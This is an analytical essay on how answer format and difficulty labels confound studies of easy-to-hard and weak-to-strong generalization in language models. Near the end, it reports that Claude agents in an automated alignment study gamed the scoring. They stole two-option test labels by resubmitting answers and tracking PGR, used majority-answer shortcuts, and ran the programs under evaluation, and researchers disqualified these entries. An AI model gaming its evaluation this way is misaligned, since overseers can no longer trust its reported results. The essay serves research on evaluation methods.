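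But puzzles with more objects also take more reasoning. In the same analysis, items that required ordering at least five things were 1.429 logits harder, and many of these probably have long lists of options as well. The property the language model judged covers how plausible the options are as well as how many there are. Cui and colleagues edited items to add or remove the properties they had found, and edits meant to make BBH items harder lowered accuracy by 24 points on average. This average covers edits for several properties, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the options.

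Scoring errors can also affect the labels. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, Cui and colleagues found that items with a faulty reference answer looked 3.7 logits harder than the rest. These items made up 1% of a 200-item test set, so the estimate is based on about two items. We would expect them to look harder, since a model that solves one correctly gets no credit.

### Kordi and colleagues: ten levels of difficulty

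Kordi and colleagues used IRT labels to test whether training on one level of difficulty helps at other levels. They took models' answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of benchmark results, and sorted the items in each dataset into ten equal bins, numbered from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest).

| Dataset | Answer format | Items | Models used for the labels | Items per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
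| ARC | Multiple choice, usually four options | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 |
| BBH | Mixed, including true/false and longer lists | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 |
| GSM8K | Free response | 1,319 | 5,870 | about 132 |
| MATH (level 5 only) | Free response | 1,324 | 4,437 | about 132 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, up to ten options | 12,032 | 4,359 | about 1,203 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | Multiple choice, number of options varies | 756 | 4,433 | about 76 |

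The researchers trained seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on a single bin, tested it on the other nine, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy before training. They estimated difficulty separately for each dataset, so the bins are not comparable between datasets. The items in bin 9 of ARC may be much easier than those in bin 9 of MATH.

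Training helped less as the difference in difficulty between the training bin and the test bin grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but much worse from bin 5 upwards. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy items. Training on any ARC bin changed accuracy on the others very little. On GSM8K, learning transferred moderately well between bins for the Qwen models, but hardly at all on most bins for the Llama models.

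These results are less encouraging than those of Hase and colleagues, who found that easy training data usually recovered 70–100% of the benefit of hard data. Kordi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from their use of finer bins and partly from their difficulty labels, which mostly correlate weakly with human measures of difficulty. For example, a third-grade ARC question about pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving was in bin 9, while an eighth-grade question about dams was in bin 0.

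#### Did the labels account for guessing?

Kordi and colleagues chose the one-parameter version of IRT, which has no guessing term, because it gave lower error and more interpretable labels. The versions they tried with a guessing term sometimes treated easy items as guessable and rated them much too difficult, or made the opposite mistake. A four-parameter version, which also allows strong models to fail easy items, put items that no model had answered in the middle bins.

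They also tried a version with a fixed guessing floor. This avoids estimating a separate floor for each item, but it cannot describe an item on which models do worse than chance. If one wrong option out of four is so tempting that only 10% of models answer correctly, no difficulty value can bring the predicted rate below 25%.

For most of the datasets, ignoring guessing probably makes little difference to the bins. GSM8K and MATH are free-response, so their guessing floor is close to zero. If every item in a dataset has the same number of options, uniform guessing compresses the difficulty scale but keeps the items in the same order, and the bins depend only on the order. Luck matters little with so many models. If 4,000 models guessed independently on a four-option item, the standard error of their success rate would be 0.7 percentage points.

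To check that the labels were stable, the researchers re-estimated them from random subsets of the models. Even with a quarter of the models, the rank correlation with the original labels was at least 0.998. This rules out much random error, but not an effect that all the models share. A short list of options, or a wrong option that every model can eliminate, makes an item look easier however many models are tested.

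Guessing could matter most in BBH, because it mixes formats in a single IRT analysis. On items that no model can solve, uniform guessing gives a success rate of 50% with two options and 14% with seven. The hard bins would then contain too many items with long lists of options, and the easy bins too many true/false items. The easiest bin does include a true/false item, which asks for the value of "( not True ) and True and False", but that problem is also easy in itself.

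If the bins differ in format, training a model on hard BBH items and testing it on easy ones changes the format as well as the difficulty. This could explain part of the loss on the easy bins. MuSR could have the same problem on a smaller scale, and its bins are so small that a score of 50% on one has a standard error of almost 6 points. A change of format cannot explain the Llama models' limited transfer on GSM8K, where every item is free-response.

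### Labelling items by the smallest model that gets them right

Burns and colleagues use a series of models of increasing size, all trained on correct answers, to label the difficulty of their yes/no language items. An item's difficulty is the size of the smallest model that, along with every larger model, gets it right. If only the second of four models is wrong, the item's difficulty is the size of the third.

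Suppose none of the four models knows the answer to a two-option item and they all guess independently. The item counts as solvable if the largest model guesses correctly, which happens half the time. It gets the easiest label if all four guess correctly, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen.

| Label | Probability with two options | Probability with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model (easiest) | 6.25% | 0.4% |
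| Second model | 6.25% | 1.2% |
| Third model | 12.5% | 4.7% |
| Largest model | 25% | 18.8% |
| Not solved by the largest model | 50% | 75% |

How much this affects the groups depends on how many items each model can solve without guessing. Suppose all four models can solve 30% of the items, all but the smallest can solve another 10%, only the two largest another 10%, and only the largest another 10%, which leaves 40% that none can solve. If the items have two options and the models guess independently on those they can't solve, about 41% of all items get the easiest label, and all four models can solve nearly three quarters of these. But 15% of all items get the largest model's label, and just a third of these are items that only the largest model can solve. The middle labels are therefore much less reliable than the easiest one.

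Models from the same family may not guess independently. If all four models made the same guess on every item they didn't know, half of the items that none of them knew would get the easiest label. Using more models reduces the number of items that get this label by luck if the guesses are independent, but doesn't help if they are identical. A mistake can also make an item look too hard. If the largest model gets an item wrong that the three smaller models get right, the rule counts the item as unsolved.

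Burns and colleagues used these difficulty labels to vary the difficulty of the training data while keeping the number of training items and the test set fixed. All the training items had correct answer labels. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder items into the training set, although for small models it fell again once the items became too hard for them. Lucky guesses put some hard items in the easy training sets, which makes the sets more alike in difficulty. The real effect of training difficulty may therefore be larger than the measured one.

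### Labels that describe a different task

Chess puzzles have difficulty labels from human players. On the website Lichess, each attempt at a puzzle counts as a game between the player and the puzzle, and both have an Elo rating that goes up when they win and down when they lose. The expected chance that the player wins is

P(solved) = 1 / (1 + 10^((puzzle rating − player rating)/400))

This is the one-parameter IRT formula on a different scale, with about 174 rating points to a logit.

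Many puzzles require several moves, and the rating describes the difficulty of the whole sequence, but Burns and colleagues train and score their models only on the first move. They call the rating a high-quality but imperfect measure of difficulty, and note that puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models.

The mismatch resembles the effect of exact match on long answers. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of finding each move, independently of the others. The player would solve a one-move puzzle 90% of the time and a four-move puzzle 66% of the time, so the four-move puzzle would be rated about 270 points higher. But the first moves are equally hard, so a model scored only on the first move would do equally well on both.

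A difference of that size is unlikely to turn an easy puzzle into a hard one in this study. Burns and colleagues set the upper limit for easy puzzles at various ratings from 800 to 1300 and count puzzles rated above 2000 as hard, so at least 700 points separate the groups. In the example, a puzzle would need about 19 moves to cross that gap. A puzzle with an obvious first move and a very difficult second one could cross it more easily.

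Models trained on easy puzzles did about as well on hard puzzles as untrained models, or slightly worse. Easy first moves among the hard puzzles should have helped the trained models, so the mismatch probably does not explain why they did not improve.

Burns and colleagues also had GPT-4 pick the easier item in pairs of language items, then turned its choices into Elo ratings. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although some of them may be easier for small models because they give more context. The ratings agreed better with human labels on reasoning tasks such as MATH than on some language tasks.

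Training on items that GPT-4 rated as easy produced very good results on hard ones, but the researchers warn that noise in the ratings could have caused this. If the labels are partly random, the easy training set contains some hard items and the hard test set contains some easy ones, which makes easy-to-hard generalization look better than it is. Random label errors from lucky guesses would have the same effect.

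### Answer length as a measure of difficulty

Hase and colleagues use the number of characters in the answer as one measure of difficulty, because longer answers may belong to more specific or complex problems. They label items up to the 30th percentile of length as easy and items above the 70th percentile as hard. Unlike a grade level or an expert's rating, answer length is a property of the format, so changing the form of the answer can change the label without changing the problem.

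If yes/no questions were labelled easy or hard by answer length, the labels would match the correct answers, because "no" has two characters and "yes" has three. A model that always answered "no" would score 100% on the easy items and 0% on the hard ones. Hase and colleagues therefore left answer length out of their tests on StrategyQA, a dataset of yes/no trivia questions.

In multiple choice, the length of the options can affect which one counts as the model's answer. Suppose researchers pick the option with the highest probability under the model, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its words. If the correct option has eight words with a probability of 0.8 each, its probability is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A wrong option with two words at 0.5 each has a probability of 25%, so it is chosen instead. Averaging the probability per word would reverse the choice. Items with long correct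 answers could therefore look hard because of how researchers pick the model's answer.

The evidence for such an effect is mixed. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell on items with longer answers in ARC but not in the MMLU science questions. The MMLU result was the only exception to the general decline they found across their measures.

Kordi and colleagues compared answer length with their IRT difficulty labels. In MATH, which is free-response, items with longer answers tended to be harder, with a rank correlation of 0.56. In three multiple-choice datasets the correlation was weakly negative: −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, −0.17 in an extended version of GPQA and −0.13 in MuSR. Format may explain some of this contrast, since a long free-response answer leaves more room for mistakes, while a long correct option may stand out from the others. But the correlation was also −0.14 in IFEval, where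 models write open-ended responses to instructions. The GSM8K item that Kordi and colleagues print includes the working in its reference answer. If they counted length the same way for MATH, the 0.56 correlation reflects the length of the solution more than that of the final answer.

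## What do the published results show once format is considered?

Answer format explains little of the main results within any one test, because the studies compare models on the same items in the same format. Format matters more when readers compare results from different tasks. It also casts doubt on one baseline, an untrained model's score on free-response mathematics.

The three studies that set up the field, Burns and colleagues (2023), Hase and colleagues (2024) and Sun and colleagues (2024), used models much weaker than those of 2026. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, later repeated the language experiments from the 2023 study. Kordi and colleagues replaced the easy/hard split with ten levels of difficulty, and in April 2026 Wen and colleagues reported what happened when AI agents worked on the problem.

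| Study | Answer format | Chance baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Yes/no, written chess move, choice between two responses | 50%, close to 0%, 50% | PGR often above 50% for the largest students on language tasks, about 10% on preferences |
| Hase and colleagues | Four options, yes/no, free response | 25%, 50% (53.9% majority class), 0% | SGR of 70–100% |
| Sun and colleagues | Free response | Close to 0% | 34.0% with human supervision on easy problems only |
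| EleutherAI | Yes/no, scored by area under the ROC curve | 50% | PGR above 0 on all 21 usable datasets |
| Wen and colleagues | Choice between two responses, yes/no | 50% | PGR of 0.23 for humans and 0.97 for agents |

### Weak supervision within one task

The central finding of Burns and colleagues is that strong students nearly always outperform their weak supervisors. Format can't easily explain this, because the student and the supervisor take the same test, and a change of scale that preserves the order of scores cannot turn a positive PGR into a negative one. The supervisor also can't have lost marks for unreadable answers on the language or preference tasks. The researchers replaced the part of each model that produces words with one that produces only a score, so every answer was valid.

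On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and PGR rose with the size of the student. That PGR rises with size is less certain than that it is positive, because large models score close to the top of the scale, where the same gain in ability adds fewer points. In an invented example, the supervisor scores 60%, a small student scores 66% with a ceiling of 75%, and a large student scores 75% with a ceiling of 90%. PGR then rises from 0.40 to 0.50 when calculated from accuracy, but only from 0.38 to 0.41 when calculated from *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory.

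In chess, PGR fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Students with those supervisors had roughly the same accuracy whatever their size, and changing the accuracy scale in a way that preserves order would not make a flat trend rise.

The chess models had seen many games before the experiment, and some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. PGR also hides this result. The students' progress would be negative if it were measured from the model without puzzle training, as in SGR. This difference comes from the researchers' choice of baseline, not from guessing.

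The study's largest improvement does depend on the answer format. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The two scores are comparable because the test was the same. But the method sets the threshold for a "yes" so that exactly half of each training batch exceeds it. This builds in the assumption that the two answers are equally common, which is true because the researchers balanced the classes.

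They say this balancing is practical only when there are few possible answers. It made little difference for most datasets and model pairs, but it made a significant difference in a few settings. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to a task like chess, or to yes/no questions with an unknown share of "yes" answers.

### Why did the preference task do so much worse?

Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on the preference task, where a reward model learns to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor and the student were fairly close in size. The answer format probably doesn't explain these low values, because its likely effects on the scores are too small or in the wrong direction.

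The language and preference tasks have the same 50% chance baseline, and a shared guessing rate cancels out of PGR. The remaining difference is that the language tasks require a yes/no answer and the preference task requires a choice between two responses. Under signal detection theory, a two-way choice gives a higher PGR than a yes/no question when the student lies between the supervisor and the ceiling. For example, if the supervisor, student and ceiling score 60%, 70% and 80% on yes/no items (invented numbers), PGR is 0.50, but it would be 0.54 in a two-way choice. Putting both tasks in the same format would therefore slightly widen the difference in PGR between them.

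People also disagree about which response is better, so some preference labels are effectively wrong. Random errors like these shrink the gap between the models, which makes PGR noisier but does not otherwise change it.

Training explains more. The three settings differ in several ways besides format and subject:

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Preference task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the supervisor | Probabilities | A single move | Probabilities |
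| Passes through the training data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | Yes, using the supervisor's labels | No | No |

Burns and colleagues showed how much such choices matter on the preference task. They first trained the models to reproduce the chatbot conversations, without showing them which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. They then stopped training when accuracy on the correct labels was highest, which isn't legitimate because it uses labels the student is not supposed to have. With the answer format unchanged, the two changes together brought PGR to about 30–40%, which they consider competitive with the other two settings.

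Format may still matter through the labels. A yes/no supervisor's label includes its uncertainty, for example as a probability of 60%. A chess supervisor's label is a single move with no probability attached, so the student is trained the same way on a wild guess as on a move the supervisor was certain of. This could contribute to the poor chess results, but the study has no experiment that separates it from the effects of the subject matter, the number of training passes or the models' previous exposure to chess games.

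Format can also confound explanations of why a method works in one setting but not another. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before, substantially improved PGR in chess, but gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on the preference task. Each result is sound on its own because it compares two methods on the same test, but the differences between the results could come from format, subject or training.

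### A replication with a different score

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It started from the 22 language datasets in the original study, split one into two versions and added two more. The student did better than its supervisor on 21 of the resulting 25 datasets.

The replication scored models by the area under the ROC curve, which for a yes/no task equals accuracy in a two-way choice, so PGR values from the two studies are not directly comparable, even on the same dataset. But the replication's score is more informative in one respect. If a supervisor says "yes" too often, a student could beat it on accuracy just by saying "yes" less often. The area under the curve doesn't depend on where a model draws the line between "yes" and "no", so the students in the replication must have been better than their supervisors at telling right answers from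 wrong ones.

On the other four datasets, all three models scored above 0.999, and EleutherAI left these datasets out of its other results. PGR means little there because its denominator is less than 0.001. A test that is too easy can therefore make PGR as uninformative as a test on which every model guesses.

The near-perfect scores are surprising for a supervisor with only half a billion parameters, since three of the four datasets test moral judgement and the fourth, OpenBookQA, tests elementary science. The converted items may contain some clue to the correct label, but this is a guess, as EleutherAI offers no explanation. If they do, that is a second good reason for dropping the datasets.

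EleutherAI also tested the confidence term. It helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, but neither of two significance tests gave strong evidence of an improvement (*p* = 0.135 and 0.079). The main reason is probably model size, since the original study had found little effect with models about this large. The choice of score could also matter. If the balanced threshold helps a student mainly by making it predict "yes" the right number of times, the benefit would appear in accuracy but not in the area under the curve.

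### Easy training data and the untrained baseline

Hase and colleagues found that training on easy items recovered 70–100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. In the main experiments, "training" means putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama 2 70B. The percentage recovered, called SGR, is calculated within each dataset, so differences in chance baseline between datasets do not affect it. The table gives the score on each whole dataset with randomly chosen examples in the prompt, then SGR on the hard items with its 95% margin of error. ARC items are split into easy and hard by school grade.

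| Dataset | No examples | With examples | Gain after correction for chance | SGR on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.9% | 91.8% | 8 points | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | 48.3% | 56.8% | 11 points | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA | 62.4% | 72.9% | 23 points | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8K | 4.8% | 56.2% | 51 points | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

Only ARC gives a precise estimate for this split. The interval for StrategyQA runs from below zero to well above 1, so its lower SGR is no evidence that easy data works less well on yes/no trivia. Guessing partly explains the wide interval. GSM8K has fewer hard test items than StrategyQA (333 compared with 427), but its interval is narrower because the gain is much larger.

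Without examples, Llama 2 solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, and with eight examples it solved 56%. Eight examples cannot teach much arithmetic, and Hase and colleagues think that training mostly draws out skills the model already has. Part of the gain may therefore come from getting the model to set out its solution in steps and end with an answer that the grader can find. The prompt without examples did include a template for this, but the template had placeholders such as "[step one]" instead of a worked solution.

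This failure could not occur on ARC and MMLU, because the untrained model always chose one of the listed answers. StrategyQA is an intermediate case, because the untrained model was scored by comparing "yes" and "no", while the trained model could reason in writing first. Examples without written reasoning raised the score to 70.0%, so most of the gain does not depend on this difference.

A low baseline inflates SGR. Suppose a prompt that taught only the format would close a fraction *f* of the gap between the untrained and the hard-trained model on GSM8K. Measured from that better baseline, the reported SGR of 0.79 would become

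(0.79 − f) / (1 − f)

If format accounts for half of the gap, SGR falls to 0.58, and if it accounts for three quarters, SGR falls to 0.16. The scores of the easy-trained and hard-trained models would not change, but less of their success would count as the result of training on mathematics.

To address the objection that their models merely learn the task format, Hase and colleagues replaced the examples with trivial questions in the right format, such as what people use to wash dishes, with soap among four options. Performance on hard items varied with the examples, and the best set was significantly better than the others in three of four comparisons. If only format mattered, the difficulty of the examples should make no difference. On StrategyQA, hard examples in the right format did not help Llama 2 at all when it answered without written reasoning.

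This is good evidence that examples teach or draw out more than format on MMLU and StrategyQA, the two datasets in the control. But the control did not include GSM8K, the one dataset where the untrained model had to write a readable answer, so the doubt about GSM8K remains.

#### Did free response make GSM8K look worse?

GSM8K also stood out when Hase and colleagues used QLoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of putting examples in the prompt. SGR stayed between 70% and 100% on the other three datasets, but generalization from easy to hard appeared weaker on GSM8K. A faulty baseline cannot explain this, because it raises an SGR between 0 and 1, so a better baseline would lower GSM8K's SGR further.

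Solution length is a more plausible cause. The hard problems take more steps than the easy examples, so a model trained on easy examples may learn to stop too soon. This would be a real failure of generalization, but a multiple-choice test without written reasoning would be unlikely to reveal it. Cut-off answers are an unlikely cause, because the researchers set the length limit high enough not to reduce the score on hard problems.

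The study's response is that easy training data does as well as hard data when the test includes problems of all levels. This helps in choosing training data, but it doesn't settle the question about hard problems, because easy data did better on the easy and medium problems, which can make up for a loss on the hard ones. GSM8K is also the only mathematics dataset of the four, so the study cannot show whether the format or the subject made the GSM8K results different.

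Two other results from the study are largely unaffected by format, because each compares models on the same hard test questions. SGR on college-level MMLU questions was 74% when the examples came from eighth-grade ARC questions, and fell to 57% with third-grade questions, which have the same chance baseline. The study also found that easy training data can be the better choice when hard labels are less reliable, for example when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones are wrong.

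### Easy and hard mathematics in one format

Sun and colleagues avoided most format problems by using a single free-response format for all five levels of MATH. They trained a reward model to grade solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3. They then used it to grade a second model's attempts at problems of every level, either to choose among many attempts or to train that model further by reinforcement learning. They reasoned that grading a solution is easier than producing one, so a reward model trained on easy problems might still be useful on hard ones.

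The main results come from a test of 500 problems. A model with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% when it made 1,024 attempts at each problem and the reward model helped choose the answer. The table gives the results for models with 7 billion parameters that made one attempt at each problem. PRM800K and MetaMath are two sets of worked solutions.

| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
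|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, levels 1–3 | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| MetaMath, levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| MetaMath, all levels, no reinforcement learning | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

The accuracy gap between easy and hard problems is real. The best model in the table scored 38 points lower on the hard ones, and guessing contributes almost nothing to either score. Rejected correct answers could explain a little of the gap, but to explain all of it, the grader would have had to reject 70% of the model's correct answers to hard problems. The three checkers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected only 5–8% of correct answers on MATH.

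The overall score overstates generalization to hard problems. The percentages imply that the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. With PRM800K, reinforcement learning raised the number of solved problems by 48, 41 easy and 7 hard. With MetaMath, it added 23 easy problems and 3 hard ones. The difference between two scores on 262 problems has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so neither gain on hard problems is clearly more than noise.

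Sun and colleagues emphasise that their best easy-trained model beat models trained on every level. It scored 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for their own fully trained model and 33.0% for an earlier one that also used reinforcement learning. It solved about six more of the hard problems than their fully trained model. These margins are too small to show that easy supervision is better, but they support the weaker claim that it was about as good on this test, and the answer format is no reason to doubt that claim.

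Without reinforcement learning, the models trained on all levels did slightly better than those trained on easy problems. The largest difference was 3.2 points, for the 34-billion-parameter model with MetaMath. With PRM800K, the differences were under a point. Sun and colleagues suggest that lower-quality solutions, like those in PRM800K, may teach a model only the format of the task, while better ones teach it how to solve the problems. If so, easy and hard solutions from PRM800K would be interchangeable because neither teaches much mathematics. A small loss from training on easy problems would then not necessarily mean that the model generalizes well.

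#### Two scoring rules for the same programs

The study also includes a programming benchmark, APPS, which shows how the scoring rule can affect the result when the answer format is fixed. Average accuracy gives a program credit for the share of tests it passes, while strict accuracy counts only programs that pass every test. The table gives both for the 300 medium-difficulty problems, called interview questions.

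| Model | Training problems | Average accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | All levels | 15.5% | 2.3% |
| Code Llama 7B | Easy only | 14.1% | 3.0% |
| Code Llama 34B | All levels | 19.9% | 5.0% |
| Code Llama 34B | Easy only | 19.4% | 6.0% |

Training on all levels looks better for both models with partial credit, but training on easy problems looks better with strict scoring. The strict differences are two or three programs out of 300, so the reversal may well be noise. Still, a researcher who reported results under only one scoring rule could draw either conclusion, depending on the rule.

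The scoring rule also affects how hard the interview questions look. With partial credit, the easy-trained 34B model's score on them is 57% of its score on introductory questions, but with strict scoring it is only 29%. The main finding holds under both rules. When a reward model trained on easy problems picked the best of 16 programs, the 34B model's score on interview questions rose to 25.8% with partial credit and 10.7% with strict scoring.

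### Automated researchers on two-option tests

Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise PGR, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter one as the student. Two human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

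Format cannot explain the difference between 0.23 and 0.97, because both figures come from the same test and the same pair of models. However, the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. This makes the best score somewhat too high, as the best of many noisy scores always is. Trying the methods on other tasks is therefore an important check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the results of the two best methods on two new tasks. In the first, the model judges solutions to mathematics problems, and in the second, it judges programs.

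| Task | Answer format | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | Choice between two responses | 0.97 | Not given |
| Mathematics | Yes/no | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Code | Yes/no | 0.47 | Below 0 |

The move from chat to mathematics changes the answer format as well as the subject, yet the best method did almost equally well. Mathematics and code both use the yes/no format, so format doesn't explain the drop between them. For the second method, Wen and colleagues point to the student's untrained predictions, which the method relies on and which are much weaker on code.

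Difficulty could also contribute to the drop. Each PGR covers both test items that resemble the training data and items that do not. In the code task, the unfamiliar items are harder programming problems than those in training, while in the chat task they come from different collections of conversations. Both kinds of item share a format, so guessing does not affect how they are weighted. But a reader cannot tell from a single PGR for code whether a method failed only on the hard problems or on all of them.

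#### Methods that use the answer format

Some of the agents' methods work only with particular formats. One method, which reached a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences, shows the student each pair of responses in both orders, rewards it for answering consistently, and averages its two answers at test time. This doesn't work for yes/no items because they have no second response to swap. The method also combines 16 separately trained copies of the student.

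Swapping the order within each pair and averaging the results is a legitimate way to cancel a preference for the first or second position, but it can make PGR harder to interpret if the strong ceiling comes from a single model that sees each pair once. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling score 60%, 70% and 80% (invented numbers), for a PGR of 0.50. If averaging adds 3 points to the student's score alone, PGR rises to 0.65. If it adds 3 points to the ceiling as well, PGR is 0.57. Part of the improvement would then come from cancelling the position preference rather than from better use of the weak labels.

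Other methods were plainly exploits. In the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. The task contains several candidate solutions to the same problem, so a model can compare their final answers and mark the most common one as right without any help from the supervisor. Converting a free-response problem into several yes/no items creates this shortcut. Balancing the right and wrong labels does not remove it, because a model can still compare answers across items.

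Two-option answers also made it easy to steal the test labels. An agent could change its answer to one item, resubmit the whole set and see whether PGR went up or down, which revealed the correct label because there were only two possible answers. With ten options it could take many more attempts, and with free response there may be no complete list of answers to try. The agents used this trick on the five items they were least sure about.

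In the code task, agents ran the programs to check whether they were correct. They also worked out which language model had written each program and which models tended to be right. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, so they should not account for the 0.97. But Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these exploits, and found that some also worked on the unfamiliar test items in mathematics and code. A high PGR on new items of the same kind is therefore weak evidence that a method uses the supervisor's labels as intended.

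#### The test on a production model

On Claude Sonnet 4, the production model, one of the agents' methods gained half a point, which was within the noise. According to the more detailed account by Wen and colleagues, this method had scored 0.78 on the original chat task, so the production test gives no direct evidence about the different method that scored 0.97. Anthropic nevertheless describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the effect "vanished" when Anthropic moved its best method to production.

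In this case, the researchers themselves suspect the answer format. The method starts from the student's own preference between two responses, which they measured by asking for a single letter, A or B. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers think the model might show clearer preferences if it could reason before choosing, or if they compared the probabilities it gives to the full responses. They had tried neither, so the method may depend on the small models it was developed on, or asking for a single letter may just have been a poor way to elicit the larger model's knowledge.

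## How can a study separate difficulty from format?

A study can separate difficulty from format if it tests both easy and hard items in each format it uses. Researchers can arrange this when they choose the items, or they can adjust for an uneven mix of formats afterwards. No adjustment works if every easy item has one format and every hard item has another. As before, numbers without a source are invented examples.

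| Design | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One format throughout | Differences in format between the groups | The result may not hold in other formats |
| Converting every item to a common format | Differences in format between the groups | Some items don't convert, and others become easier or harder |
| Matching easy and hard items on format and option count | Differences in the matched features | Items without a match go unused |
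| Reweighting to a common mix of formats | Differences in the mix | More noise, because small groups of items count for more |
| Crossing format with difficulty | Confounding, since the study can estimate both effects | More items to write or more answers to collect |
| Regression or IRT with a format term | Format effects that the model describes correctly | Assumptions that may be wrong |

### Using one format for every item

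The simplest design uses one format throughout, as Sun and colleagues did with MATH, but its difficulty labels must still reflect how hard the questions are for language models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example from GPQA Diamond, where every question has four options. NIST estimated how hard each question was for 22 models and found that these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty levels the question writers had chosen.

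If the items come in several formats, researchers can convert them to one. Converting multiple choice to free response loses items that depend on their options, such as questions that ask for the best option or refer to figures in the options (*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, 2026). If this removes more hard items than easy ones, the two groups may cover different subjects, so researchers should count the items lost from each group.

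Conversion can also change the difficulty of the remaining items by different amounts. The question "Which of 37, 43, 47 and 59 divides 2,491?" takes at most four divisions. Without the options, finding a prime factor by trying each prime in turn takes 15 divisions, because the smallest prime factor is 47, the 15th prime. Removing the options from "What is 47 × 53?" matters much less, since most solvers would do the same multiplication either way.

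*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends removing the answer options, and cites evidence that students find questions harder without them. The paper counts the added difficulty as an advantage, because a harder test stays useful for longer as models improve. In an easy/hard comparison, however, difficulty labels based on success rates in the multiple-choice format may no longer be right. Researchers can re-estimate difficulty after the conversion, using models that are not part of the experiment.

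When an item is instead converted to multiple choice, its difficulty depends partly on the new wrong answers. *SuperGPQA* (2025) instructs its annotators to base these on the steps of the solution. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, converts true/false questions to multiple choice so that one metric covers both. Its multiple-choice items contain two to five statements, and an option is wrong if it misjudges any of them. A model therefore has more to judge in an item with five statements than in one with two, however difficult the law is.

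### Matching and reweighting

Suppose a benchmark has 400 easy and 400 hard items, some multiple-choice with four options and some free-response. The table shows how many a language model gets right.

| | Four options | Free response | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 288 of 320 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 352 of 400 (88%) |
| Hard | 56 of 80 (70%) | 160 of 320 (50%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |
| Gap | 20 points | 30 points | 34 points |

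The pooled gap of 34 points is larger than the gap within either format. Most of the easy items have answer options and most of the hard ones do not, so the pooled gap includes some of the benefit of having options.

Reweighting gives each format the same weight in both groups. If the two formats count equally, the easy score is (90 + 80)/2 = 85% and the hard score is (70 + 50)/2 = 60%, a gap of 25 points. The uneven mix of formats therefore accounts for 9 points of the original 34-point gap.

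The size of the gap depends on how the formats are weighted. It is 22 points if both groups are given the easy items' mix of formats, which is four-fifths multiple choice, and 28 points if both are given the hard items' mix. Researchers should choose the mix before they see the results, and also report the gap in each format.

Reweighting is still necessary after correcting for chance. The correction lowers the multiple-choice scores to 86.7% and 60%, but the pooled gap falls only to 33.3 points, because the options in this example help the model more than uniform guessing would. Weighting the formats equally after the correction reduces the gap to 28.3 points.

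Researchers could instead match the groups by drawing 80 items at random from each of the four cells. The expected gap is again 25 points, but matching uses only 320 of the 800 items, and the gap's standard error is 4.7 points, compared with 3.8 for reweighting. Researchers planning the benchmark from the start could put 200 items in each cell and reduce the standard error to 3.0 points.

Matching is more useful when the easy and hard items also differ in other ways, such as option count, answer length and subject. A table with a cell for every combination would have many nearly empty cells, but researchers can still pair each hard item with the most similar easy one.

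### Asking the same questions in both formats

Matching and reweighting on format assume that items in different formats are otherwise alike. This may be false if, for example, the multiple-choice items come from school exams and the free-response items from competitions. A crossed design can avoid the problem by asking every question in both formats, or by choosing a format at random for each question. This design only works for questions that make sense in both formats.

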